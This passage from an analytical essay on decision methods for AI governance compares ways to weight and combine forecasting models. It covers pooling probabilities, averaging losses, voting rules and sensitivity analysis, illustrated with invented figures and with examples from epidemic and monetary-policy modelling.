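Partial copying is harder to correct for. The invented panel moved from 0.10 to 0.20 after its members read the fast-progress model. If the analyst sets the similarity between the panel and that model at 0.5, each gets a weight of 0.29 and the base-rate model gets 0.43. Evaluation capacity then ranks first with a combined loss of 24.3, and licensing and waiting tie at 25.0. With a similarity of 0.2, licensing stays ahead. The formula also takes weight from the fast-progress model, even though its forecast wasn't based on either of the others. A fairer correction might be to keep equal weights and use the panel's original answer of 0.10, but then all three options have a combined loss of exactly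 25. The case for licensing at equal weights therefore depends on how much the panel's revision improved its forecast.

Climate scientists can estimate how similar two models are by comparing their maps of simulated temperature and rainfall. Most AI forecasts give a date or a probability, and two of them may agree because both are right, so their similarity should be judged from the sources they share. Past errors are not much help in judging similarity. *Forecast combinations* reports that weights that ignored correlations between errors tended to do better than weights that accounted for them, because forecasters could seldom estimate the correlations well.

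When similarity between models is hard to quantify, the analyst can sort them into families, give each family the same weight and divide that weight among its members. Equal weights on Epoch AI's five models give 20% by 2050. Three of the five take an outside view, extending a historical pattern without modelling the technology. Giving that family half the weight and the other two models the rest raises the figure to 22.5%. The change is small here, but it would grow with each historical model added to the list.

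### Who sets the weights, and when

Each option in the invented table can rank first under weights that would sound reasonable in a meeting (invented figures).

| Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model | First-ranked option | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Licensing now | 25.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Building evaluation capacity | 21.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Waiting | 15.0 |

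The people who set the weights should see what each model assumes and how it has performed, but not the loss table. An official who had seen the losses could choose weights that favored the option she preferred and defend them, perhaps sincerely, as a sober view of the evidence.

Interests can influence weights long before anyone argues over them. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors, and they want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. They describe how OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. A benchmark like this would be a poor basis for a seed question, since one interested party could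 influence the answer.

A weighting scheme also affects forecasters' incentives. According to *Forecast combinations*, someone in a winner-take-all contest does best by exaggerating whatever she knows that the others don't. An expert who learns that only the top scorers will get weight has a similar reason to gamble. Cooke's method is safer because over many questions its combined score favours honest answers.

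People can have a stake without realising it. Epoch AI builds compute models, and its staff gave a compute model the most weight. They may have understood it best, or they may have trusted the kind of model they worked with, and we can't tell which from the weights alone. A government could choose people from several fields to set the weights, exclude anyone an option would directly help or hurt, and publish each person's weights, as Epoch AI did. Elected officials should still choose the value weights, since those reflect what the public cares about.

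For most AI decisions today, a defensible default is to give each family of models equal weight, with a reduction for documented overlap. To check whether the ranking changes, the analyst can replace these weights with the weight-setters' own credences. Analysts should estimate weights from past accuracy only once they have at least a few dozen independent outcomes of the relevant kind.

Before anyone calculates a combined loss, the analyst should write down and date the list of models and families, the weighting scheme, any priors and cut-offs, and the similarity of each pair. The same document should include the seed questions, because choosing them later would let the analyst choose the weights indirectly. If someone later finds an error in a model's code, the analyst should correct it and publish the rankings from before and after the change, with the reason for it.

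## Combining probabilities, outcomes or rankings

Averaging the expected losses in the invented table with equal weights puts licensing first. The analyst could instead have merged the three models earlier, by averaging their probabilities and their estimates of remaining harm and then calculating one set of losses. She could also have merged them later, by ranking the options under each model and counting the rankings as votes. With the same models and weights, both alternatives put evaluation capacity first.

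### Pooling the probabilities

Pooling merges several probabilities for the same event into one. The most familiar rule is the weighted arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool:

pooled probability = sum over models k of (w_k × p_k)

The main alternative works with odds, p / (1 − p), so that a probability of 0.20 becomes odds of 0.25. The weighted geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, raises each model's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

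pooled odds = product over models k of [p_k / (1 − p_k)]^(w_k)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

This amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Suppose the fast-progress model has a weight of 0.4 and the panel and the base-rate model have 0.3 each (all figures for the three options are invented). The weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.015 = 0.315. Converted to odds, the probabilities are 1.5, 0.25 and 0.053. The weighted geometric mean of these odds is 0.321, which is a probability of 0.243.

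To calculate losses from one pooled probability, p, the analyst also needs one figure for the harm that remains under evaluation capacity. Averaging 85, 60 and 60 with the same weights gives 70. Licensing then has a lower expected loss than evaluation capacity when 20 + 20p is less than 5 + 70p, which is when p is above 0.30. The arithmetic mean is above 0.30 and the geometric mean is below it, so changing only the pooling rule changes the choice.

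The two rules differ most when one forecast is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasters who assign an event probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean is about 0.25, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.03. If the base-rate modellers in the worked example lowered their forecast from 0.05 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean would fall from 0.315 to 0.300, while the geometric result would fall from 0.243 to 0.089, low enough to rank waiting first. That larger drop is right if the modellers have learned something, but dangerous if they are just overconfident. A forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric result zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

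### New evidence and extremising

Suppose an incident occurs that all three groups consider three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each group then multiplies its odds by three. The geometric mean gives 0.49 whether the analyst pools the three forecasts before or after updating. The arithmetic mean with fixed weights gives 0.50 if the analyst updates first and 0.58 if the analyst pools first.

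Statisticians call this consistency *external Bayesianity*. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that the geometric pool has it whenever the weights sum to one, and cites a proof that no other rule in a broad class does. But the arithmetic mean fails the test only because the weights stayed fixed. If each weight is the probability that a model is right, the incident should change the weights too, since the fast-progress model gave it a higher probability than the others did. Bayes' rule moves the weights from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to about 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. With these new weights, updating the models before averaging them also gives 0.58.

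The case for the geometric mean is stronger when all the forecasters are weighing evidence about the same world. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log-odds measure the strength of evidence. If several experts start from the same prior, the geometric pool gives the belief of an imaginary expert whose evidence has the average strength of theirs.

An average may be too cautious if each expert holds a different piece of the evidence. Two witnesses who each saw half of an accident should together be surer than either is alone. *Extremising* corrects for this by multiplying the averaged log-odds by a factor above one, which pushes the pooled probability away from one half. In the worked example, a factor of 1.5 moves the geometric pool from 0.243 to 0.154. Waiting then ranks first, because it beats evaluation capacity below about 0.167. The three ways of pooling the same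 forecasts with the same weights now favour three different options (invented figures):

| | Arithmetic mean: 0.315 | Geometric mean of odds: 0.243 | Extremised by 1.5: 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | **26.3** | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Building evaluation capacity | 27.1 | **22.0** | 15.8 |
| Waiting | 31.5 | 24.3 | **15.4** |

How far to extremise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works this out for pairs of forecasts. The right factor is 2 when the two forecasts rest on independent evidence and a common prior of one half, and 1, meaning no extremising, when both repeat the same evidence. When the forecasters shared one observation and each had one of her own, the best single factor was 1.2, and some error remained because the right correction varied from case to case. The paper also cites studies in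 which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But AI forecasters draw on many of the same measurements and read one another's models, so a large factor would be hard to defend.

With two forecasts, a factor of 2 amounts to multiplying their odds. This rule depends heavily on the prior, which is what the forecasters believed before they looked at any evidence about AI. If everyone started from one half, multiplying all three odds in the worked example gives a probability of about 0.02, lower than any of the models' forecasts. If everyone started from 0.05, two of the forecasts would count as evidence for the event, the third would add nothing, and the result would be about 0.88. Nobody has recorded the forecasters' priors, so an analyst should not multiply the odds.

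### Matching the rule to what the forecasts mean

Tammet and colleagues derive the conditions under which each rule gives exactly the right answer. The arithmetic mean is right when the numbers describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. In their example, the answer to a question about "Cambridge" is yes with probability 0.3 if the person asking means the English city and 0.8 if she means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the combined probability is 0.55, and it can never be lower than 0.3 or higher than 0.8. The geometric mean is right when two forecasters have the same evidence, or when both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of two.

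In their simulations, choosing the wrong one of these two rules sometimes did very little harm. Where the reports described alternative cases, the geometric mean scored almost as well as the arithmetic mean, and multiplying the odds did much worse. The harm also depended on the probability at which the decision changed. With two equally weighted forecasts, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of one half, so all three lead to the same decision when it depends only on whether an event is more likely than not. In another test, a system had to decide whether to send an answer for review, and each review added a fifth of the loss from releasing a faulty answer. With independent evidence, a mismatched rule led to a loss of 0.182 per case, compared with the lowest attainable loss of 0.165. The results cover only pairs of forecasts whose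 relationship is known, and nobody knows exactly how AI forecasts are related. But the invented government's choice changes at 0.167 and 0.30, well away from one half, so it can't count on the rules agreeing.

Epoch AI used both rules in its 2023 review. It took the arithmetic mean of the explicit models' probabilities because their assumptions conflict. For the judgement-based forecasts, it used the geometric mean of odds. These forecasters had already taken everything they knew into account, so Epoch AI reasoned that it should follow good forecasting practice in combining their information. The resulting median dates were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements.

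Epoch AI warned that the combined dates depended on the weights and even more on the method of aggregation, especially for the models. With Epoch AI's average weights, pooling the published probabilities for 2050 gives 29% arithmetically and 24% geometrically for the models, but 57% either way for the judgements. Epoch AI reported 27% for the models because it averaged fitted curves instead of these rounded probabilities. Like the weights, the pooling rule matters little when the forecasts are close.

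The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* poses a case that is harder to classify. Two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%, and a layperson doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If she believes that one expert understands the subject and the other doesn't, the experts' figures describe alternative cases and she should use 5.5%. If she thinks both are competent and have read the same evidence differently, 3.2% is easier to defend. To decide which description is true, the analyst has to ask how the experts reached their figures.

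The invented table contains both kinds of forecast. The fast-progress and base-rate models rest on rival assumptions, but the panel members have presumably considered both. An analyst who followed Epoch AI's reasoning could first average the two models arithmetically, which gives 0.364 with their weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and then combine the result geometrically with the panel's 0.20. The pooled probability is 0.309, and licensing ranks first by less than half a point. This narrow lead is a weak basis for a law, and it also depends on using 70 for the harm left by evaluation capacity, a figure that doesn't come from any of the models.

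### Averaging the losses instead

The analyst can avoid the average of 70 by calculating each option's loss inside each model and averaging only the losses. With equal weights, this changes which option ranks first (invented figures):

| | Average the probabilities and harms, then calculate the loss | Calculate the losses, then average them |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | 25.7 | **25.7** |
| Building evaluation capacity | **24.4** | 27.0 |
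| Waiting | 28.3 | 28.3 |

Only the figure for evaluation capacity moves. The average probability is 0.283 and the average harm left is 68.3, so the expected harm from the averages is 19.4. But the expected harm under the three models is 51, 12 and 3, and the average of those is 22. The general relation is:

average of (p × h) = average p × average h + covariance of p and h

Here *h* is the harm left if the event happens. The covariance is positive when models that give a high probability also give a high remaining harm. That happens in this example because the fast-progress model makes the event most likely and evaluation capacity least effective. Averaging the inputs separately combines a moderate probability with moderate effectiveness, a combination that none of the models predicts. It underestimates expected harm under evaluation capacity by 2.6 points, which is more than that option's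 apparent lead of 1.3 points. For licensing and waiting, the harm left is the same in every model, so the covariance is zero and both methods agree.

The error can also go the other way. If fast progress also gave evaluators much better tools, reducing the remaining harm to 40 under that model, averaging the inputs would give a loss of 20.1 for evaluation capacity, while averaging the losses would give 18.0. An analyst can't correct for this with general caution, because the direction of the error depends on why the probability and the effect vary together.

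The same problem can arise inside a panel. Suppose one member puts the event at 0.30 and the harm left by evaluation capacity at 80, and another gives 0.10 and 40. Their averages, 0.20 and 60, match the panel's figures in the table and give a loss of 17. But the losses calculated separately for each member are 29 and 9, which average 19. Evaluation capacity would still beat waiting, but by 1 point instead of 3. Organisers should therefore keep each expert's answers together and not publish only the average for each question.

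If an option leaves the same harm in every model, averaging its losses across models gives the same result as using the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. Anyone who averages losses is therefore treating the models as alternative cases, only one of which applies. That description fits the fast-progress and base-rate models fairly well. It fits less well for several panels of people who have read the same papers, where one high forecast can dominate the average even if it has no better evidence than the others.

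The losses also have to be in the same unit. They are in the invented table, but real forecasters might all use the phrase "severe harm" while some mean deaths, others economic damage and others a lasting loss of human control. If the analyst can't convert these into one measure, the average has no clear meaning, although each group could still rank the options.

### Counting rankings as votes

Each model in the worked example ranks the options from lowest to highest expected loss:

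| | Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Licensing | Evaluation capacity | Waiting |
| Second | Evaluation capacity | Waiting | Evaluation capacity |
| Third | Waiting | Licensing | Licensing |

In a *Borda count*, an option gets points for its position in each ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. Evaluation capacity gets 4 points, waiting 3 and licensing 2. Evaluation capacity also wins a pairwise vote against each of the other options. It is above licensing in the panel and base-rate rankings, and above waiting in the panel and fast-progress rankings. An option that beats each of the others in pairwise votes is a *Condorcet winner*, though some sets of rankings don't have one.

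Other voting rules can work poorly with only three models. First-past-the-post counts first places, so the options tie with one each. The Alternative Vote eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the next choice. Because all three options are tied, the winner depends on which is eliminated first. Evaluation capacity wins if either of the others is eliminated, but if evaluation capacity is eliminated, the panel's vote transfers to waiting, and waiting wins. Coombs' method eliminates the option with the most last places. That is licensing, with two, and evaluation capacity then beats waiting by two votes to one.

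Voting still gives each model a weight, even if the weights are equal, so near-copies of a model can distort a vote as easily as they distort an average. If the analyst entered the base-rate model twice, for example, evaluation capacity and waiting would tie in both the Borda count and the pairwise vote between them.

### Votes among epidemic models

Epidemiologists have tested voting on real collections of models. Probert, Nicol and colleagues (2022), in *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, argue that averaging projections treats figures as comparable when they may not be. For example, the definition of "hospitalised cases" can differ between models. If each model only ranks the interventions, figures are compared only within a model, where the definition is the same for every intervention.

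They also object that one outlier can decide an average. In their illustration, four models project outcomes of 0, 200, 10 and 20, and the rule is to take action 1 if the outcome is below 25 and action 2 otherwise. The rule selects action 1 for three of the models, but action 2 for their mean, which is 57.5. This is a good warning against averaging inputs, because the example averages the projections before applying the rule. It is a weaker argument against averaging losses, because it leaves out how bad each action would be under each model. If action 1 would be disastrous under the second model and action 2 only slightly wasteful under the others, action 2 should be chosen even though only one model supports it, just as people insure their houses against fires that are unlikely in any given year.

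Probert and colleagues applied first-past-the-post, the Borda count, the Alternative Vote and Coombs' method to two cases. The first was a hypothetical outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in a county resembling Cumbria in England. Four models, from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, each simulated five interventions 100 times, which produced 400 rankings. The researchers left out a fifth model because it covered only four interventions, and they knew of no voting method for models that can assess only some options. This problem would be common in AI governance, where a forecaster may have a view on evaluations but not on licensing.

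For this outbreak, the choice of objective mattered much more than the choice among the four rules. For each objective, all four rules and the mean projections produced the same winner. When the aim was to cull as few cattle as possible, vaccinating animals within 10 kilometres of infected premises won, with 42.1% of first places. When the aim was to end the outbreak quickly, culling within 3 kilometres won, with 55.9%, although it came last in 56.4% of the rankings for the first objective.

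The second case used one ranking from each of 37 models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Reducing transmission at funerals won under all four rules, and 22 of the models ranked it first. Ranking the interventions by mean projected cases instead put reducing community transmission first. The two interventions were close in the Borda count, at 197 points to 191. (The paper's abstract reports that votes and means agreed in both cases, but its results and discussion state that they disagreed on Ebola.)

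The researchers then tested whether adding poor models would change the results. Some of these models ranked the interventions at random. Even with ten times as many random models as genuine ones, the original choice for foot-and-mouth disease won more than 60% of the time under every rule. Others were biased, always putting one intervention first and ordering the rest at random. These changed the winner only when the intervention they put first already had strong support. In that situation, one or two biased models could be enough when the aim was a short outbreak, for which there were only four genuine models. In the Ebola case, the Borda count was the rule whose result was easiest to change, because second and third places also earn points. A government comparing three or four AI forecasts should probably worry more about one extra model that shares another's bias than about noise.

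### When projections differ but rankings agree

The Ebola models came from an earlier study with a more encouraging result. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) recoded the 37 published models and started each with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the projections ranged from 184 cases to 9,887. Yet safer funerals ranked first in 22 models and second in another seven, and reducing community transmission ranked in the top two in 33. Most of the public debate was about how many people would fall ill, but that disagreement had little bearing on which interventions to choose.

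This is the best evidence from another field that forecasters can agree on a ranking while disagreeing widely about the future. But the ranking depended on what each intervention was assumed to achieve. Li and colleagues assumed that every intervention changed its target by 30%. When they raised the reduction in community transmission to 50% and kept the others at 30%, 32 of the 37 models ranked it first. A similar change in the harm assumed to remain under the evaluation capacity option would change the ranking in the invented table.

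The agreement also came partly from models that resembled one another. Seventeen of the 37 had the simplest structure, with no separate stage for hospitals or funerals, and all 17 favoured reducing transmission at funerals. Li and colleagues had to infer the effect of each intervention in these models from the average shares of transmission in the eight most detailed models, so the 17 votes largely repeat one calculation. They acknowledge that such choices may hinder fair comparisons. Of the other 20 models, ten ranked reducing community transmission first and five ranked reducing funeral transmission first. If the 17 similar models counted as one, first-past-the-post would choose community transmission by ten votes to six, the same choice as the mean projections. Li and colleagues found more generally that rankings differed more between model structures than within them, which is a good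 reason to give each family of models one vote.

So the Ebola example doesn't show that outliers distorted the mean, though they may have, as Probert and colleagues suggest. The vote was vulnerable too, because nearly half the votes came from models with the same structure. Neither method reliably favours compromise. Community transmission was a first or second choice under almost every Ebola model, and it won on the mean but lost the vote. The invented table gives the opposite result for evaluation capacity, which wins the vote but loses on the mean, although it is first or second under every model.

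### What a vote leaves out, and what can upset it

A vote ignores the size of the losses. The pairwise vote favors evaluation capacity over licensing by two to one, although licensing's 24-point lead under the fast-progress model exceeds its combined deficits of 7 and 13 points under the other two. If the harms under the fast-progress model were ten times as large, the losses there would be 140 for licensing, 515 for evaluation capacity and 600 for waiting. The order would be the same, so the vote would still choose evaluation capacity. Ignoring the larger figures is right if they only reflect a different scale, but reckless if they count the same kind of harm as the other models' figures.

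Another weakness of the Borda count is that adding an option can reorder the others. Suppose an official adds two voluntary pledges to the invented list. Neither reduces the harm, and they cost 2 and 2.5, so both are worse than waiting under every model. They rank below evaluation capacity under the fast-progress model and the panel, but above it under the base-rate model, where spending 5 on evaluation looks wasteful. With five options, a first place now earns 4 points. Waiting gets 9 points and evaluation capacity 8, so adding the pledges makes waiting win. Probert and colleagues added models but not options, so their tests could not have revealed this. The pledges don't change the pairwise vote between evaluation capacity and waiting, or the average losses of those two options, so both methods are harder to manipulate in this way.

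An analyst who distrusts the common scale but wants to keep some information about the size of losses can rescale them within each model, so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1. With equal weights and the original three options, the averages are 0.35 for evaluation capacity, 0.48 for waiting and 0.67 for licensing. Evaluation capacity ranks first because it is not far behind the best option under either the panel or the base-rate model. But rescaling also makes a strong assumption about units by treating the gap between best and worst as equally important in every model. Adding an option worse than all the others would also stretch the scale and could change the ranking.

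### Which level to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the models agree about what each option does and whether their losses share a unit.

| What the analyst has | What to combine | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgements about one event, from people who agree on what the options do | Probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
| Models with rival assumptions, and losses in the same unit | Losses | Weighted arithmetic mean |
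| Models without a common unit, or that provide only an order | Rankings | Pairwise votes, with one vote for each family of models |

These methods can work together in one comparison. For the invented government, the panel's organiser could pool the members' probabilities geometrically if the members roughly agree on how well evaluation capacity works. If they don't, the organiser should calculate a loss for each member and average the losses. The analyst would then add the panel's losses to the table next to those of the two explicit models and average across the three.

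Averaging losses seems the best default for AI governance because an option's effectiveness will often depend on the pace of progress. Rules that take two years to write, or tests that take months to design, work worst in the models where the danger comes soonest, and any method that averages the inputs separately would miss this. The main exception is when the forecasts describe harms that can't be put on one scale. A vote is then better than an average, which would wrongly treat the harms as comparable.

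A vote is also an easy way to check an average, since the analyst already has the rankings. If the two disagree, as they do in the worked example, she should find the model whose large differences decide the average and check whether its harms are on the same scale as the others'. Here that is the fast-progress model. If its 85 points of remaining harm are on the same scale as the panel's 60, the vote gives her no reason to abandon licensing. She should record the level of combination and the pooling rule in the same dated document as the weights.

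## Testing whether the ranking changes with the weights

With equal weights and averaged losses, licensing ranks first in the invented example, 1.3 points ahead of evaluation capacity. Before acting on that, the government should find out how far the weights can move before another option takes the lead. The tests all start from the original losses (invented figures, like all those for the three options):

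| | Fast-progress model | Expert panel | Base-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| Building evaluation capacity | 56 | 17 | 8 |
| Waiting | 60 | 20 | 5 |

### Dominance

One option *dominates* another if its loss is no higher under any model and lower under at least one. An analyst can drop a dominated option without discussing weights, because no weighting gives it a lower combined loss than the option that dominates it. No option in the table dominates another, since each has the lowest loss under one of the models. But waiting dominates both of the voluntary pledges that upset the Borda count, because they cost something and reduce no harm. An analyst who had checked for dominance before the vote would have removed them.

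An option can also fail to rank first under any weights even though no other option dominates it. Suppose an official proposes a smaller evaluation team that costs 3 and leaves harm of 80, or 93 under the fast-progress model. Its losses are 58.8, 19 and 7. It does better than waiting under the first two models and better than full evaluation capacity under the third, so neither option dominates it. But those two options' losses average 58, 18.5 and 6.5, which is lower under every model. At least one of the two therefore has a lower weighted loss than the smaller team, whatever the weights.

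Dominance depends on the experts' estimates of harm, not on the weights. If the experts estimated that evaluation capacity leaves harm of 95 under every model, waiting would dominate it.

### Switching points

A *switching point* is the weight at which the preferred option changes. To find one, the analyst has to decide what happens to the other weights when one of them moves. The simplest assumption is that the other two models share the remainder equally. If *a* is licensing's lead over evaluation capacity under the fast-progress model, and *d* is its average deficit under the other two, then:

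switching point = d / (d + a)

Licensing leads evaluation capacity by 24 under the fast-progress model and trails it by 7 and 13 under the other two, an average deficit of 10. If those two models split the remaining weight equally, the ranking switches when the fast-progress model's weight is 10/34, or 29.4%. Licensing ranks first above that weight, and evaluation capacity ranks first below it. Equal weights give the fast-progress model 33.3%, so lowering its weight by four percentage points is enough to change the choice.

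Near a switching point, a small error in the weight adds little expected loss. Each percentage point of weight changes the difference between the two combined losses by 0.34, so a government that misjudged the weight by five percentage points there would add less than two points to its expected loss. By comparison, 24 points are at stake if the fast-progress model is right.

The result also depends on how the remaining weight is divided between the other models. If it all goes to the panel, licensing takes the lead when the fast-progress model's weight reaches 22.6%. If it all goes to the base-rate model, waiting leads until the fast-progress model's weight reaches 36.4%, when licensing overtakes it. The equal weight of 33.3% lies between these thresholds, so a report that gives only one of them could make licensing look either securely ahead or behind at that weight.

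### A map of all weightings

With three models, the analyst can draw every possible weighting as a point in a triangle. Each corner gives one model all the weight, and the centre gives each model a third. If *f*, *p* and *b* are the weights on the fast-progress model, the panel and the base-rate model, the table's losses give three conditions:

- licensing beats evaluation capacity when 24f > 7p + 13b
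- licensing beats waiting when 28f > 4p + 16b
- evaluation capacity beats waiting when 4f + 3p > 3b

Each condition becomes a straight line across the triangle. The lines meet where the fast-progress model has a weight of 1/3, the panel 1/9 and the base-rate model 5/9, and all three options have a combined loss of 25. Licensing therefore loses its lead if about 0.22 of the weight moves from the panel to the base-rate model, even if the fast-progress model keeps the 1/3 it has at the centre.

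The lines divide the triangle into three regions. An analyst can cut each region into smaller triangles and add up their areas. Each small triangle's share of the whole area is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix whose rows are the weights at its three corners.

| First-ranked option | Corners of the region (fast-progress, panel, base-rate) | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | (1, 0, 0), (7/31, 24/31, 0), (1/3, 1/9, 5/9), (4/11, 0, 7/11) | 50% |
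| Evaluation capacity | (0, 1, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/3, 1/9, 5/9), (7/31, 24/31, 0) | 29% |
| Waiting | (0, 0, 1), (4/11, 0, 7/11), (1/3, 1/9, 5/9), (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 21% |

For licensing, the two smaller triangles cover 0.430 and 0.071 of the map.

The map is most useful when each weight-setter marks on it the weights she chose before seeing the losses. Everyone can then see whether the group's weights all fall in one region or span more than one. If two people's weights fall in the same region, their disagreement doesn't affect the choice.

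### Rank acceptability

The last column shows each option's *rank acceptability*, which is the share of all admissible weightings under which it comes first. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced the idea for groups whose members need not state their preferences. The method finds the weights that would make each option the preferred one. It was designed for value weights, but the arithmetic is the same for model weights.

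With more than three models, the areas are hard to calculate by hand, so a computer draws random weightings and counts how many fall in each area. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses 100,000 draws in an example about a dean comparing students. With that many draws, the standard error for a share near 50% would be about 0.16 percentage points.

*SMAA-2* extends the method from first place to every rank, which changes the picture a good deal here (invented figures):

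| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| Evaluation capacity | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Waiting | 21% | 24% | 55% |

Licensing is nearly always either the best option or the worst, while evaluation capacity is almost never the worst. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) describes the best alternatives as those with some share of the first ranks and almost none of the lowest, which fits evaluation capacity better than licensing. A government that has to keep a coalition together may care more about avoiding the worst option than about the first column.

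The method also averages the weightings that favour each option. Among those that favour licensing, the fast-progress model has an average weight of 0.53. The panel averages 0.58 among those that favour evaluation capacity, and the base-rate model averages 0.69 among those that favour waiting, so the case for waiting depends most heavily on a single model.

The 50% is the chance that a randomly drawn weighting ranks licensing first, not the probability that licensing is the right choice. Some descriptions of the method encourage the second reading. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) calls the index the probability that an alternative holds a given rank, and IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, a guide from a European research project on medicines, describes the results as "ranked probabilities".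 These probabilities depend on the distribution from which the weightings are drawn, and *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes explicit that this distribution is an input to the method. Drawing the weightings uniformly is the analyst's decision and provides no evidence about AI.

Small changes to that decision move the shares a long way (invented figures):

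| Weightings included | Licensing | Evaluation capacity | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| At least 0.2 for each model | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| Panel's weight at least equal to each of the others | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| All, with the base-rate model entered twice | 32% | 25% | 43% |

The second and third rows use "admissible" correctly, excluding weightings that break a limit everyone agrees on. One modest agreement about the panel puts evaluation capacity far ahead. In the fourth row, the duplicate model doubles the share for waiting.

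A further reason not to treat the shares as probabilities is that combined losses are linear in the weights. Someone whose uncertainty about the weights matches a uniform draw should therefore use the average weighting, one third each, which favours licensing by 1.3 points. The 50% does not affect that decision, but describes how much room other people have to disagree with it.

### Low weights and large stakes

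The switching point depends on the size of the losses as well as their order. In the earlier case where all harm under the fast-progress model is ten times larger, licensing's lead over evaluation capacity under that model grows from 24 to 375, and the switching point falls from 29.4% to 10/385, or 2.6%. Licensing now ranks first on 95% of the map. Someone who gives the fast-progress model only a one in twenty chance of being right would still choose licensing.

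By the early 1970s, the data suggested that higher inflation does not lower unemployment in the long run, yet American inflation stayed high for another decade. To suggest why, Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, constructed a hypothetical central bank that considers three models. In the first, the bank can lower unemployment permanently by accepting more inflation. In the second, it can do so only temporarily. In the third, inspired by Robert Lucas and Sargent himself, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so planned inflation should be zero. Each quarter from 1960 to 2002, the bank re-estimates the models, updates their weights by Bayes' rule and picks the policy with the lowest average loss.

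The weight on the Lucas–Sargent model rose from 0.01 to about 0.5 by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975. But the best policy for the bank still involved high inflation, because under the other two models zero inflation would have produced unemployment as bad as in the Great Depression. For most of the period before 1985, the expected loss from zero inflation was infinite under at least one of those two models, which ruled the policy out as long as that model had any positive weight. The loss is the sum of squared unemployment over all future quarters, slightly discounted. If unemployment grows by a factor of 1.2 each quarter, which is roughly what the estimates implied in the mid-1970s, its square grows by a factor of 1.44, and no ordinary discount rate can keep the sum finite.

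Cogley and Sargent also varied the starting weights, raising the second model's weight from 0.01 to as much as 0.60, and the recommended inflation rate hardly changed. An analyst who tested only the weights would have called this policy robust, although it depended on the predictions of two models that the data had nearly ruled out.

Those predictions were sensitive to how the regressions were set up. For the end of 1975, the two alarming models estimated that reducing inflation by one percentage point would cost 58% and 25% of a year's output. Both models came from regressions with inflation as the dependent variable. With unemployment as the dependent variable instead, the same two models gave costs within one percentage point of zero. The result therefore depended far more on the choice of dependent variable than on the weights.

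This is a less certain explanation of what the Federal Reserve did. In the 1970s, the hypothetical bank's preferred inflation rate was often higher and more erratic than the actual rate. By Cogley and Sargent's own account, the leading policy economists of the time also gave the alarming models high probabilities, so they didn't need a disaster predicted by a low-probability model to argue for caution. Still, the paper is hard to dispute as a demonstration of what averaging losses can do.

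### If an alarming model decides the choice

If a model with almost no weight can decide policy, anyone who wants a particular policy has an incentive to propose a model that predicts enough harm to justify it. In the worked example, multiplying the harm under the fast-progress model by 1,000 lowers the switching point to about 1 in 3,900. Few people would be confident enough to give any published model a lower probability than that. Someone who opposes licensing could do the same with a model in which licensing causes the disaster, perhaps by driving developers to a country with no rules.

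One reply is that losses have a limit. Unemployment can't exceed 100%, so the infinite loss in the inflation study comes from extending an equation far beyond the range where it could hold. Suppose harm in the worked example can never exceed 1,000. Licensing could then lead evaluation capacity by at most 985, in a model where the event is certain, licensing prevents all the harm and evaluation capacity prevents none. A model with a weight below about 1% could not put licensing ahead, whatever it predicted. The limit is hard to choose, because people who count only those now alive would set it many orders of magnitude lower than people who count all future generations, and no forecast can settle which of them is right.

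Another reply is to ignore models below some minimum weight. Cogley and Sargent mention a version called "Occam's window", which excludes models whose probability falls below a threshold, because a bank that kept adding exotic models might find that every policy led to disaster under one of them. A floor is easy to apply, but it can determine the choice by itself. With harm ten times larger and a weight of 4% on the fast-progress model, licensing ranks first. A 5% floor removes that model, and the other two options tie for first. A floor can also remove a view that many people hold if that view is split into three variants with 2% each, so the analyst should apply the floor to the combined weight of each family of models.

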